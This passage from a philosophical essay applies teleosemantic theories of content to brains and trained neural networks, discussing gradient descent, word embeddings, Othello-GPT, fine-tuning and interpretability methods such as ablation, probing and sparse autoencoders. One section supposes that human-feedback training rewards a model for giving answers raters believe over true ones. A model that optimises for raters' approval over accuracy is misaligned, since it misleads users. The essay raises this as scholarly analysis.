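A theory that bases content on Cummins functions can give Swampman contents immediately. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, proposes one. Let *x* be a neural component of a system, and let *A* be an explanation of something the system can do. Then *x* represents C, relative to *A*, if and only if:

1. *x* is capable of tracking C, and
2. *A* adequately explains what the system can do, in part by appealing to *x*'s capacity to track C.

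Hacohen applies this to the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we move our heads. Nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that correlates with the head's velocity, and the brain turns this signal into a command to the eyes. If the head turns right at 30 degrees per second, the eyes have to turn left at the same speed. The explanation of steady gaze relies on the correlation, so on Hacohen's account the fibres represent the head's velocity, whether or not they evolved to do so.

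On Cummins's account, however, a part that can't contribute to the larger system seems to have no function. If disease stopped the fibres in someone's ear from responding to movement, the fibres could therefore no longer misrepresent the head's velocity. Hacohen replies, following Peter Godfrey-Smith and Cummins himself, that functions belong to types of part. Fibres of this type track the head's velocity, so a particular fibre that can't do so is malfunctioning.

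We then need to say what determines a type's function. If it is whatever most members of the type do, then a virus that damaged these fibres in nine people out of ten would leave most of them tracking nothing, and the patients' fibres would no longer count as malfunctioning. We also need to explain why a diseased fibre belongs to the same type as healthy ones. The natural answer is that they have a common origin, but that makes the account depend on history again. If Swampman had formed with a defective inner ear, it would be unclear which healthy ears his should count as a failed version of.

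Some errors involve no malfunction. When someone spins on an office chair for a while and then stops, healthy nerve fibres from the inner ear signal for several seconds that the head is turning in the opposite direction. Hacohen defines misrepresentation as a malfunction of tracking, so he has to call this a malfunction or deny that the signal is false. On Millikan's theory, the signal can be false even though the ear is working as it should.

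Hacohen's first condition also requires covariation if tracking means correlation, as it does in his example. The condition is a form of reading 1 (present covariation) that applies to types of component and allows individual components to fail.

On this account, content also depends on what someone is explaining. The frog's signal may represent small dark moving things in an explanation of how its visual system sorts what reaches the eye, and food in an explanation of how frogs stay fed. The signal then has a definite content within each explanation, but one might wonder whether that content belongs to the frog or to the people explaining it.

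### Whether content explains anything

Frances Egan thinks researchers supply the content. In the precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she denies that any special relation connects a mental state with what it is about. She holds that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that attributions of content always depend on practical purposes. She doesn't deny that the vehicles, the states that carry content, are real. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies call realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows".

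On Egan's view, the explanatory part of a theory in computational neuroscience specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the processes that compute it, and what its states covary with in normal surroundings. Content is a gloss that helps readers relate this explanation to a capacity they already care about, such as recognising faces. A neuron's activity may covary with faces, with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line. Egan argues that a scientist describes it as representing faces because this makes the point of the research clear.

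Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

1. Content is explanatory only if it belongs to the theory itself and is not just a gloss.
2. It belongs to the theory only if scientists partly use it to tell apart the states they posit, and only if a natural relation determines it.
3. Scientists tell states apart by the mathematical functions they compute, and choose contents partly for convenience.
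4. Content is therefore not explanatory.

Heemskerk accepts the first two steps and offers a counterexample to the third, from Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 work on monkeys. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers. Twenty-five described shape and came from the positions of landmarks such as the hairline and the eyes. The other 25 described appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They found that cells in one set of brain areas mostly encode shape, while cells in another mostly encode appearance. Both kinds of cell compute a dot product, meaning they multiply each number describing the face by a weight and add up the results.

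In a simplified case with two numbers, a face has values 10 and 5 and a cell has weights 0.6 and 0.8, so the result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. The arithmetic is the same whether the numbers stand for the width of the face and the height of the eyes or for the hue and texture of the skin. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish the two kinds of cell by content and not by mathematical function. The real cells differ in their weights, but he argues that no mathematical principle determines those weights, which describe how each cell responds to particular features of faces.

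Egan could reply that covariation is already part of her explanation, so she can distinguish the cells without appealing to content. Heemskerk answers that a state covaries with far too much. Faces usually come with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising faces. He therefore also requires that earlier stages of processing be able to distinguish the condition, and that later stages be able to decode it, which means recovering it from the cell's activity. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the next cells respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. Later stages then can't decode the colour from the cell's activity, even though an experimenter could work it out from a recording.

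Both limits concern the animal's own processing, so they don't depend on what a scientist finds convenient to say. For the toad, they favour something like Neander's content, since Heemskerk suggests that a toad may be able to decode only the presence of little black dots, even if flies are what make it more likely to feed. They also lead him to agree with Egan that saying the cells represent faces is only a gloss, because Chang and Tsao define shape precisely and test for it but give no such definition of a face.

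By Heemskerk's own standard, the content *shape* is not yet certain either. Chang and Tsao reconstructed the faces that monkeys were looking at from recordings of about 200 cells. This shows what researchers can decode, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes the same thing. A stronger test would be to stimulate some of the shape cells and see whether the monkey mistakes one face for another in the way the cells' tuning predicts. If it does, we would have to explain its mistake by mentioning a shape that no face in front of it had. Egan could say that this is just the shape that normally makes those cells fire. But she would then be explaining an error by a condition that is absent when the error occurs, which is much of what other philosophers want content for.

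## What functions the states of a trained network have

In most of the examples so far, a state got its function from evolution, an animal's learning or an engineer's plan. The states inside a trained neural network don't clearly fit any of these cases. Engineers choose the network's architecture, its data and the measure of its errors, but a unit that fires for dogs forms during training without anyone designing it. On Millikan's theory, the unit represents nothing unless training can give it a proper function, however well it covaries with dogs. If training can do so, the theory can assign the unit a content, which may differ from what it responds to.

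### How gradient descent changes a network

A network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and they usually start out random. During training, a program runs the network on an example and calculates the loss, which measures how far the output is from the target. It then calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The program uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating these steps many times is called gradient descent.

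A simple example is a network with one hidden unit. The input *x* is 1 for an image of a dog and 0 for any other image. The unit's activation is *h* = *w* × *x*, and the output is *y* = *v* × *h*, where *w* and *v* are weights. The target is also 1 for an image of a dog and 0 for any other image, and the loss is (target − *y*)². The weights start at *w* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.4.

1. An image of a dog gives *h* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.2, so the loss is 0.8², or 0.64.
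2. The gradient is −0.64 for *w* and −0.80 for *v*, so raising either weight would lower the loss.
3. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises to 0.564 and *v* to 0.48.
4. The same image now gives an output of about 0.27 and a loss of about 0.53.

The result of training depends heavily on the targets. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program called SmartCredit, which learns from millions of old cases to match the credit scores that human assessors gave. With different training data, the same initial network could have become a program that judges people's political affiliation.

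### Whether training is selection

Natural selection works on a population in which some variants leave more copies than others, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network, and the alternatives to its current weights are hypothetical. In the example, *w* rose to 0.564 because a higher value would do better, not because 0.564 had already done well. Millikan's first condition for a proper function requires an item to exist because of what earlier items of its kind did. A critic can therefore conclude that training resembles calculation more than selection.

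This objection is convincing about a single step but less so about training as a whole. Each step starts from the weights the last one left, so the network is a slightly altered copy of its predecessor. If the rise in *w* had made the loss worse on later images, later steps would have tended to reverse it. A unit that persists through many thousands of steps therefore does so partly because of what it did during training.

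Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 1 per cent, a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss falls to under a hundredth of its original size after 500 steps, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007. A weight stays large because its effect on the loss keeps counteracting the decay.

Some teleosemantic theories don't require a population of competing variants. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three processes that Shea accepts as sources of function: natural selection, contribution to the persistence of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. In learning, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition to behave that way. For example, when a single rat learns to press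 a lever, earlier presses strengthen the habit by producing food, so a press counts as successful if it produces food.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, conclude from Shea's view that language models could represent things even without an evolutionary past. Anyone who denies that a network has functions because there is only one of it would also have to deny that a rat's learned states have them.

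Training doesn't give a function to everything in the trained network, however. Without weight decay, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero could remain in the network indefinitely. It might happen to covary with dogs, but it would have no function because it never affected the loss.

The weights might also have functions under Millikan's second condition. Engineers made the training algorithm to lower the loss by producing suitable weights, so the weights might derive functions from the algorithm, as the pattern on a chameleon's skin does from the mechanism that produces it. Like the radiation alarm's function, these would depend on people's intentions, which already have content. That would be circular in a theory of how content first arose, but such a theory doesn't need to appeal to trained networks.

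### Producers and consumers inside a network

Training adjusts weights, but researchers mostly ask about activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) locate a language model's representations in its temporary activations, not in its lasting weights, which encode what the model has learned. An activation that occurs only once has no selection history of its own. It can still have a derived function if training favoured the weights that produce it because they produced activations that correspond to conditions by some rule. A bee's dance at an angle no bee has used before has a derived function in the same way.

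In the small network above, the weight *w* and the input belong to the producer of the activation *h*, and the weight *v* belongs to its consumer. A language model has many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) and passes on a revised list. Earlier layers produce activations, and later layers use them to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

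Gradient descent also fits these parts to each other, as Millikan's theory requires. The gradient for *w* depends on the value of *v*:

| Value of *v* | Gradient for *w* on the image of a dog | Effect on *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.64 | Rises |
| 0 | 0 | No change |
| −0.4 | 0.96 | Falls |

The image and the target are the same in each row. How training changes the producer depends on how the consumer currently uses the activation, and the gradient for *v* depends on the activation the producer supplies. Both weights change to reduce the same loss, so the conflicts of interest that complicate signals between animals do not arise.

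Deciding which consumer to consider is harder. Several later layers may use the same activation in different ways, and all of them help to reduce the loss. If we describe a consumer's function only as reducing the loss, every activation it uses seems to represent whatever reduces the loss, which is as unhelpful as saying that a frog's signal represents *reproduction enhancer*. Papineau's remedy was to look at the most immediate effect each part is supposed to have. For a network, that means working out what each later component calculates, the kind of analysis Landau and Keren recommend for finding out what models represent.

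### Mallory on word embeddings

Fintan Mallory applies the theory to a much simpler case, in which the consumer is easy to identify. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations whose descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. According to a Umeå University announcement of a talk on the project, the algorithm is Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013.

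In one version of Word2Vec, each word has an embedding **v** and a separate context vector **u**. The program goes through a body of text collecting pairs of words that occur near each other, and mixes them with random pairs. It estimates the probability that a pair is real by multiplying the embedding of one word by the context vector of the other, number by number, adding up the results to get a score *s*, and calculating:

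P(real pair) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Gradient descent then adjusts both vectors to improve the estimate.

Suppose the embedding of "dog" is (2, 0), and the context vectors of "bark" and "sail" are (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1). The score for "dog" with "bark" is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The score with "sail" is −2, which gives a probability of 0.12. If the program uses one random pair for every real one, a score of 2 is accurate when "bark" occurs near "dog" about e², or 7.4, times as often as it would by chance.

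Millikan's definitions can then supply both kinds of content:

1. The producer is the part of the program that sets and retrieves the embedding, and the consumer is the calculation that turns it into probabilities.
2. The consumer has the function of giving high probabilities to real pairs and low probabilities to random ones.
3. The embedding of "dog" leads it to give a high probability to "bark" and a low one to "sail". This is the directive content.
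4. Doing so has reduced the loss because "bark" really does occur near "dog" unusually often, and "sail" does not. This is the descriptive content.

On this account, the embedding of "dog" is about the word and not about dogs. The embedding would be just as accurate if all dogs had died out, as long as people kept writing about them in the same way.

Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents. In Word2Vec this follows from the arithmetic, since adding a vector **d** to any embedding changes its score with a given context word by the same amount, the dot product **u** · **d**, where **u** is the context word's vector. If **d** is (0, 2) and the context vector of "she" is (0, 1), adding **d** takes "king" at (2, −1) to "queen" at (2, 1), and "actor" at (−1,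 −1) to "actress" at (−1, 1). Both changes raise the score with "she" by 2, so each new embedding represents "she" as 7.4 times as common nearby as the old one did.

One can always find some correspondence of this sort, as Shea's waggle code showed. But here the consumer determines which one matters, because it applies the same calculation to every word.

Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. On one reading, the embedding of "queen" is about the contexts in which that word appears, while the direction from "king" to "queen" is about a difference in context that many pairs of words share.

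Embeddings are also an unusual case for the claim that content requires covariation. The embedding of "dog" is the same every time the program uses it, so it doesn't covary with any condition. Across the whole vocabulary, however, words whose embeddings have a higher second number occur more often near "she". The covariation belongs to the set of embeddings, as in reading 4 (correspondence of the system), and training improved this relation between vectors and text.

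### What predicting text selects for

A large language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, as Mallory's embeddings do. The argument from selection history can be put like this:

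1. A state represents the condition that explains why training kept the mechanism that produces it.
2. Pre-training keeps mechanisms because they improve the prediction of the next token.
3. Whether a prediction succeeds depends on which tokens occur together in the text, not on whether the text is true.
4. The states of a pre-trained model therefore represent facts about which tokens occur together.

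The third step is clearest where people often write something false. Suppose that 80 of 100 sentences about why bulls charge at a cape mention its red colour, and 20 mention its movement, which is the real cause. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "movement" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives "red" 0.1 and "movement" 0.9 is closer to the truth but has an average loss of 1.86, so pre-training favours the first model.

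*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) draws a similar conclusion. It argues that because training consists entirely of predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs language models may have are about statistical correlations between tokens. But what a process selects for overall doesn't settle what each selected state is about. Evolution selects for reproduction throughout, yet a frog's signal is about food, or a fly, or a small dark moving thing.

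Goldstein and Levinstein deny that training on text means a model lacks representations. They argue that teleosemantic theories require genuine representations to come from a selective process similar to evolution, and that training a language model is such a process. They acknowledge that training directly favors plausible or pleasing text, not truth. A model might still represent the world as a means of producing such text. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but treat exactly what the models represent as a further question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, training could settle the status question and leave the content-determination question open.

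Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the numbers inside a language model could refer to things outside language, whether or not anyone interprets them. They set two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of doing so. For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it may acquire in the course of predicting. Their argument about pre-training, which they offer more tentatively, has roughly this form:

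1. There are many more ways to describe situations than there are situations.
2. A model can therefore predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation behind it than by memorising sequences of words.
3. Training consequently favours some internal states because they track situations.
4. States that training favours for this reason have the function of carrying information about those situations.

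Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers have found that some of its internal states encode which player holds each square and affect the moves it predicts. Suppose that 1,000 sequences of moves lead to 50 board positions. A network that tracks positions needs to link only those 50 positions to legal moves, while one that memorises sequences needs 1,000 entries. Tracking positions also works for a new sequence, for which there are no statistics to memorise. This favours *the board is in such a position* as the content of these states, just as a single formula in the bees would have favoured the simpler waggle code.

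A defender of the co-occurrence view can reply that the sequence of moves determines the position, so a fact about the board is also a complicated fact about the text. The disagreement over Othello may therefore be mostly about terminology, but the disagreement over bulls is not, because no amount of writing about capes determines what makes a bull charge. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, with clear rules and a fixed set of pieces and positions, and claim only that pre-training gives states content about the world in some limited domains.

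Similarity between models can't settle what their states represent. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, suggesting that larger models organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways because they are all approximating the same reality. Landau and Keren object that two models can organise inputs alike while it remains unclear what either represents. They also report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues in which many of the similarities disappeared once the researchers corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

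### Whether fine-tuning makes states about facts or about beliefs

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on further examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores determine how the language model's weights change. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this stage:

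1. The norms that raters apply include factual accuracy.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world.
3. Fine-tuning therefore preserves some states because they carry information about the world that helps produce accurate answers.
4. Those states have the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent when the information is wrong.

The model need not be very accurate for this argument to work, just as the hoverfly's signal need not be.

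*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts that fine-tuning changes what a model's states represent, but holds that it redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in annotations of the model's outputs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, makes a related objection. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms whose success depended on feeding and fleeing. A language model succeeds by producing adequate language, and Cojocariu argues that its connection with the world is only derived from that of the people who rate it.

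Suppose raters judge answers to 100 questions and all share a misconception about 10 of them, including the one about bulls. A state that leads the model to give the answer they believe earns a reward 100 times, while one that leads it to give the true answer earns a reward 90 times. Millikan settled the frog's case by asking what causes each successful meal. Here, the rater's belief in the answer causes each reward, including the 10 for false answers, and the answer's truth matters only because it usually leads the rater to believe it.

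Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that most human knowledge is second-hand too. Few people have had any contact with enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it. This is a good reply to the claim that indirect information is not enough, so it supports their first condition. It doesn't answer the objection about selection, which concerns what a state was rewarded for. They could also appeal to the intentions of the developers, who ask raters to reward accuracy because they want the model's outputs to be true. The model's states may then have the function of tracking facts, just as a radiation alarm has the function of detecting leaks, whatever its builders tested it on.

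The case that a network's states represent human beliefs is weaker when the training feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a program might run the code that a model writes and reward the model when the code sorts a list correctly. A person chose the test, but the reward depends on what the code does, and no rater has to believe that it works. If a state survives this training because it tracks what a line of code will do, there is at least as much reason to say that it is about the code as that it is about anyone's beliefs.

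Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that giving a model a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In the SayCan system, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into a series of steps for a robot. The language model's training took no account of whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to the robot gave its states no new functions. In a later commentary on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that newer models for controlling robots, by contrast, learn from images, bodily states and sequences of actions together. Training preserves at least some of these models' states because those states help the robot act successfully.

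These accounts also suggest that a network's contents might not match human concepts. A model could track some condition that matters for prediction or reward but has no name in any language. If so, a researcher who tests the model's states only against familiar concepts such as *dog* may find a fairly good match and still get the content wrong.

### A control account without history

Bechtel's later account gives different results because it depends on what a controller does now. Suppose an untrained network has, by chance, the same weights as a trained one. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this case Swamp LLM, after Swampman, and conclude that the network's states have no content. Without a history of selection, they argue, there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even a brief period of fine-tuning would begin to provide one.

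Bechtel could attribute content sooner. Suppose a machine that plays Othello on a real board contains a chance duplicate of Othello-GPT. The machine feeds each move to the network and then makes a move the network predicts. The network's internal states carry information about the board, and its later layers use that information to keep the play legal. On Bechtel's account, these states represent the board from the first game. If someone enters a move wrongly, the network misrepresents the position, which explains why it then attempts an illegal move.

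The two approaches also differ on robots like SayCan's. If engineers began sending the language model reports of what the robot had done, and the model used them to choose the next step, Bechtel could say at once that some of its states represented the robot's progress. Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to ask whether any earlier training had given those states a suitable function.

The implications of a control account are less clear for a model that only answers questions. Its answers affect the conversation, so the conversation is the obvious candidate for the plant, the system being controlled. A state that carries information about the user's last question, and that later layers use to keep the reply relevant, would represent something about that question. A state that responds to the word "bull" usually has no present role in controlling bulls, and bulls now affect it only through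 what people write. Bechtel's account could allow this state to represent bulls as an outside condition that affects the conversation, but the connection is remote.

Correctness is also harder to define without a history. Bechtel judges whether the body's clock is correct by what the body needs. A conversation has no such needs, and if the needs of the model's users determine which states are correct, the same state could become a misrepresentation when a different person uses the model.

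### Whether teleosemantics presupposes the use it needs

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu is concerned with states that stand for something, that the system uses in a way that is sensitive to what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. The objection to teleosemantics has four steps:

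1. On teleosemantic theories, a state has content only if it has the right history of selection and the right kind of use downstream.
2. The right kind of use is use of the state as a guiding representation.
3. A system that uses states in this way already has representations.
4. Teleosemantics therefore presupposes representation when it is asked to explain how representation begins.

Every theory leaves something unexplained, but Wu thinks this gap is more serious than most, and compares it to explaining how the first replicator appeared by appealing to genetic replication. Wu does not object to natural selection itself, which requires no representation, or claim that teleosemantics is wrong about what gives existing representations their content.

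The second step is the weak point. Millikan's theory needs a consumer whose response to a state has a function, and we can describe that response without mentioning content. At the start of training, *v* in the small network is just a number that multiplies *h*, and nothing in the network uses *h* as a representation of a dog. Training then changes *w* and *v* together, and the resulting arrangement persists because it has reduced the loss. Every stage can be described in purely causal terms, and none requires the network to have representations beforehand.

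Wu anticipates such an answer, and replies that a physical description doesn't explain why the states it describes count as representations. The same reply applies to theories based on mechanisms, such as Piccinini's, and would apply to Bechtel's. A teleosemanticist can answer that being a representation is the same thing as having the right history and use, so the explanation isn't missing a step. This answer is only as good as the theory's account of misrepresentation and successful behaviour, but the theory can defend this identity without assuming it at the outset.

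Trained networks make one part of Wu's question more pressing, which is how much of this history a state needs before it has a content. After a single step of gradient descent, *w* and *v* have barely changed, and little of what the unit does is due to its past effects, but after a million steps nearly all of it may be. Millikan's definition does not specify how much is enough. A teleosemanticist could allow functions, and so representations, to emerge gradually, but would then have to accept that there is no definite answer to whether some states early in training represent anything.

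Wu also uses language models to illustrate how a system can encode statistics without using content. The evidence includes evaluations from 2023 and 2024 in which models reasoned less well when a problem's logic did not match familiar associations. Wu does not take this to prove that language models lack representations, and the evaluations tested models of that period. Such errors would not show that a state has no content, since a state can fail to perform its function. They are better evidence about which content a state has. If a model's answers follow the usual wording of a problem even when the facts described have changed, the states that produce those answers probably track the wording.

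## What selectivity and use each show about a learned feature

Researchers can test whether a model's states track wording or facts by checking which inputs activate a state, or by changing the state and observing the output. Neither method could find a learned feature that covaries with nothing, because if a network always gives the same activations for the same input, any activation that varies across inputs covaries with some property of the input. For example, suppose a unit is active for some inputs and silent for others, and let C be the property of being one of the inputs that activate it. Then P(C | active) = 1 and P(C | silent) = 0.

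Every unit in a trained network covaries with some condition C, though there may be no word for C and it may interest no one. Trained networks therefore can't provide an example of a state that represents something while covarying with nothing. They can still help with the narrower question of whether a feature has to covary with the content that a theory assigns to it. A feature might have the content *dog* because of how later layers use it, and yet be active mostly for foxes.

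### Units that respond to one class

Much of the early evidence about selectivity and use came from networks that classify images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit with an index modelled on those that neuroscientists use. Let μ₁ be the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ its average activation for all the other classes:

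selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. A unit with an average response of 0.9 to dogs and 0.1 to everything else scores 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated the units one at a time, fixing each unit's activation at zero and measuring how much worse the network did. If selective units matter most, removing them should do the most damage. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network that classified small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. The results were similar with mutual information instead of the index.

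Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of the damage from ablating a unit. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Ablating that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one class changes the overall figure by 0.06 points. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it is a good predictor of the largest loss on any single class.

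Papineau's idea of specific functions would lead us to expect this, because any one unit affects overall accuracy only indirectly. To find out whether a network uses a unit, a researcher has to know roughly how to measure success.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out a further limit of ablation in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it developed with, but not whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Ablating one unit may also have no effect if several units do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training, adding a loss term that penalised class selectivity, so gradient descent had to find a way to classify the images without it.

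One network, trained on the same kind of small photographs, was just as accurate when its average selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered its accuracy by around 2 per cent. Another network, with more classes to learn, became over 2 per cent more accurate when its units were less selective. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units to mixtures of units, and found that it mostly had not.

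A unit can have no selectivity for the classes a researcher chose and still covary perfectly with something else, so these networks don't show that a unit can represent something it does not covary with. Suppose a network must say whether exactly one side of an image is red. One unit fires when the left side is red, and another fires when the right side is. If the four combinations are equally common, the left-hand unit fires for half of the images in each class, so its class selectivity is zero. Yet ablating it reduces the network's accuracy from 100 per cent to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The natural content for this unit is *the left side is red*, and the unit fires exactly when that is true.

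### Information that a network does not use

A probe can succeed even when later layers make no use of what it finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports networks that encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. In one experiment with artificial data, a probe recovered, well above chance, a property that varied at random and had no bearing on the task. Barez and colleagues add that a sufficiently powerful probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain no information about the property.

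Selectivity and use each occur without the other in a network that counts objects. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained the network on images of black squares and rectangles until it counted from one to ten without mistakes. It has one token for each patch of an image and an extra token, CLS, from which it computes its answer. They measured covariation by training linear probes to recover the total count from single tokens.

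To test use, they copied activations from one image's run into another's, a method called activation patching. Suppose one image contains a square and a rectangle, and a second contains only the same square. If copying the square's activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from one to two, later layers use some information about the count from that activation.

| Token | Can a probe recover the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
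|---|---|---|
| Object token, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object token, final layers | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, with about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | Yes |

The object tokens in the final layers carry information that nothing uses, so they are good evidence that covariation does not suffice for representation, at least for theories that require a consumer. The object tokens in the middle layers don't show that covariation is unnecessary, because their activations must differ between images with different counts. Otherwise, copying them could not move the answer towards the count of the image they came from. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into an image with one, the answer rose to two but never to three. This imprecision fits the low accuracy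 of the probes, and suggests that the activations covary with the count weakly, or in a form that a linear probe can't easily read.

Negative results from patching also need careful interpretation. Huang and Chang suggest that attention, the process by which tokens pass information to one another, may still be writing to the CLS token in the middle layers. If so, later layers would overwrite what the experimenter copied there, and patching would have little effect even if some of the original contents normally survived.

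### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now look for directions in activation space instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to find them. It receives one of the model's activation patterns and has to reproduce it by adding together as few items as possible from a large dictionary of directions. In symbols, it approximates an activation *h* as

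*h* ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₙ**d**ₙ

where each **d** is a direction and nearly all of the numbers *z* are zero for any given input. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature, and its *z* is the feature's activation.

For example, suppose a model has just two units, with activations (3, 4). Suppose also that the dictionary contains only three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), where a real one would contain thousands. The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training would favour the second because it needs only one feature.

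The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the model's activations using few directions at a time, while the model was trained to predict text. The model's later layers therefore may not use a direction that helps with reconstruction. In the terms of a theory like Millikan's, such a direction is a candidate vehicle, and someone still has to show that it has a consumer, meaning a part of the model that uses it.

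### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared such labels with ones based on a feature's effects. One of their methods multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible token, and lists the tokens that score highest. Another amplifies the feature while the model runs and records the tokens whose scores rise most.

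The researchers tested every label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the label was right, and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active on average for the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it wrote short texts, then did the same with two random features. A language model then chose which of the three sets of texts best matched the label, so a useless label would pass a third of the time by chance.

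Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature usually did better on the input test, and labels based on the feature's effects did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 points. Labels that combined the two generally did best on both tests. One feature was most active in passages about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. A researcher could not tell from either label alone that the feature seems to help the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

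Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together. For another 23, the label from effects was a more general version of the other label, and for 13 there was no clear connection. Since every label had passed its test, bad labelling alone is unlikely to explain the mismatches.

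A feature with two labels resembles one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. The feature for trade wars might have the descriptive content *this passage is about business rivalry* and the directive content *use the vocabulary of war*. But the labels are only evidence of such contents. A label based on the inputs that activate the feature covers all of them, including false alarms, whereas a descriptive content is the condition that explains why using the feature has succeeded. A label based on the feature's effects describes what happens when an experimenter amplifies it, which may not be the effect that led training to keep it.

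A feature's effects can also reveal something about it when there is no record of covariation. In some autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 model, up to 29 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning that no text in the researchers' data had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of dead features, worked out which tokens they promoted or suppressed, and built new prompts from those tokens. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the sampled features from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9 per cent of those from another part of each layer. A researcher who had assumed that these features meant nothing because they hadn't activated in the original data would have been wrong about many of them. They aren't examples of content without covariation, however, because suitable texts may have activated the same directions during the model's training.

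### Whether activations predict effects

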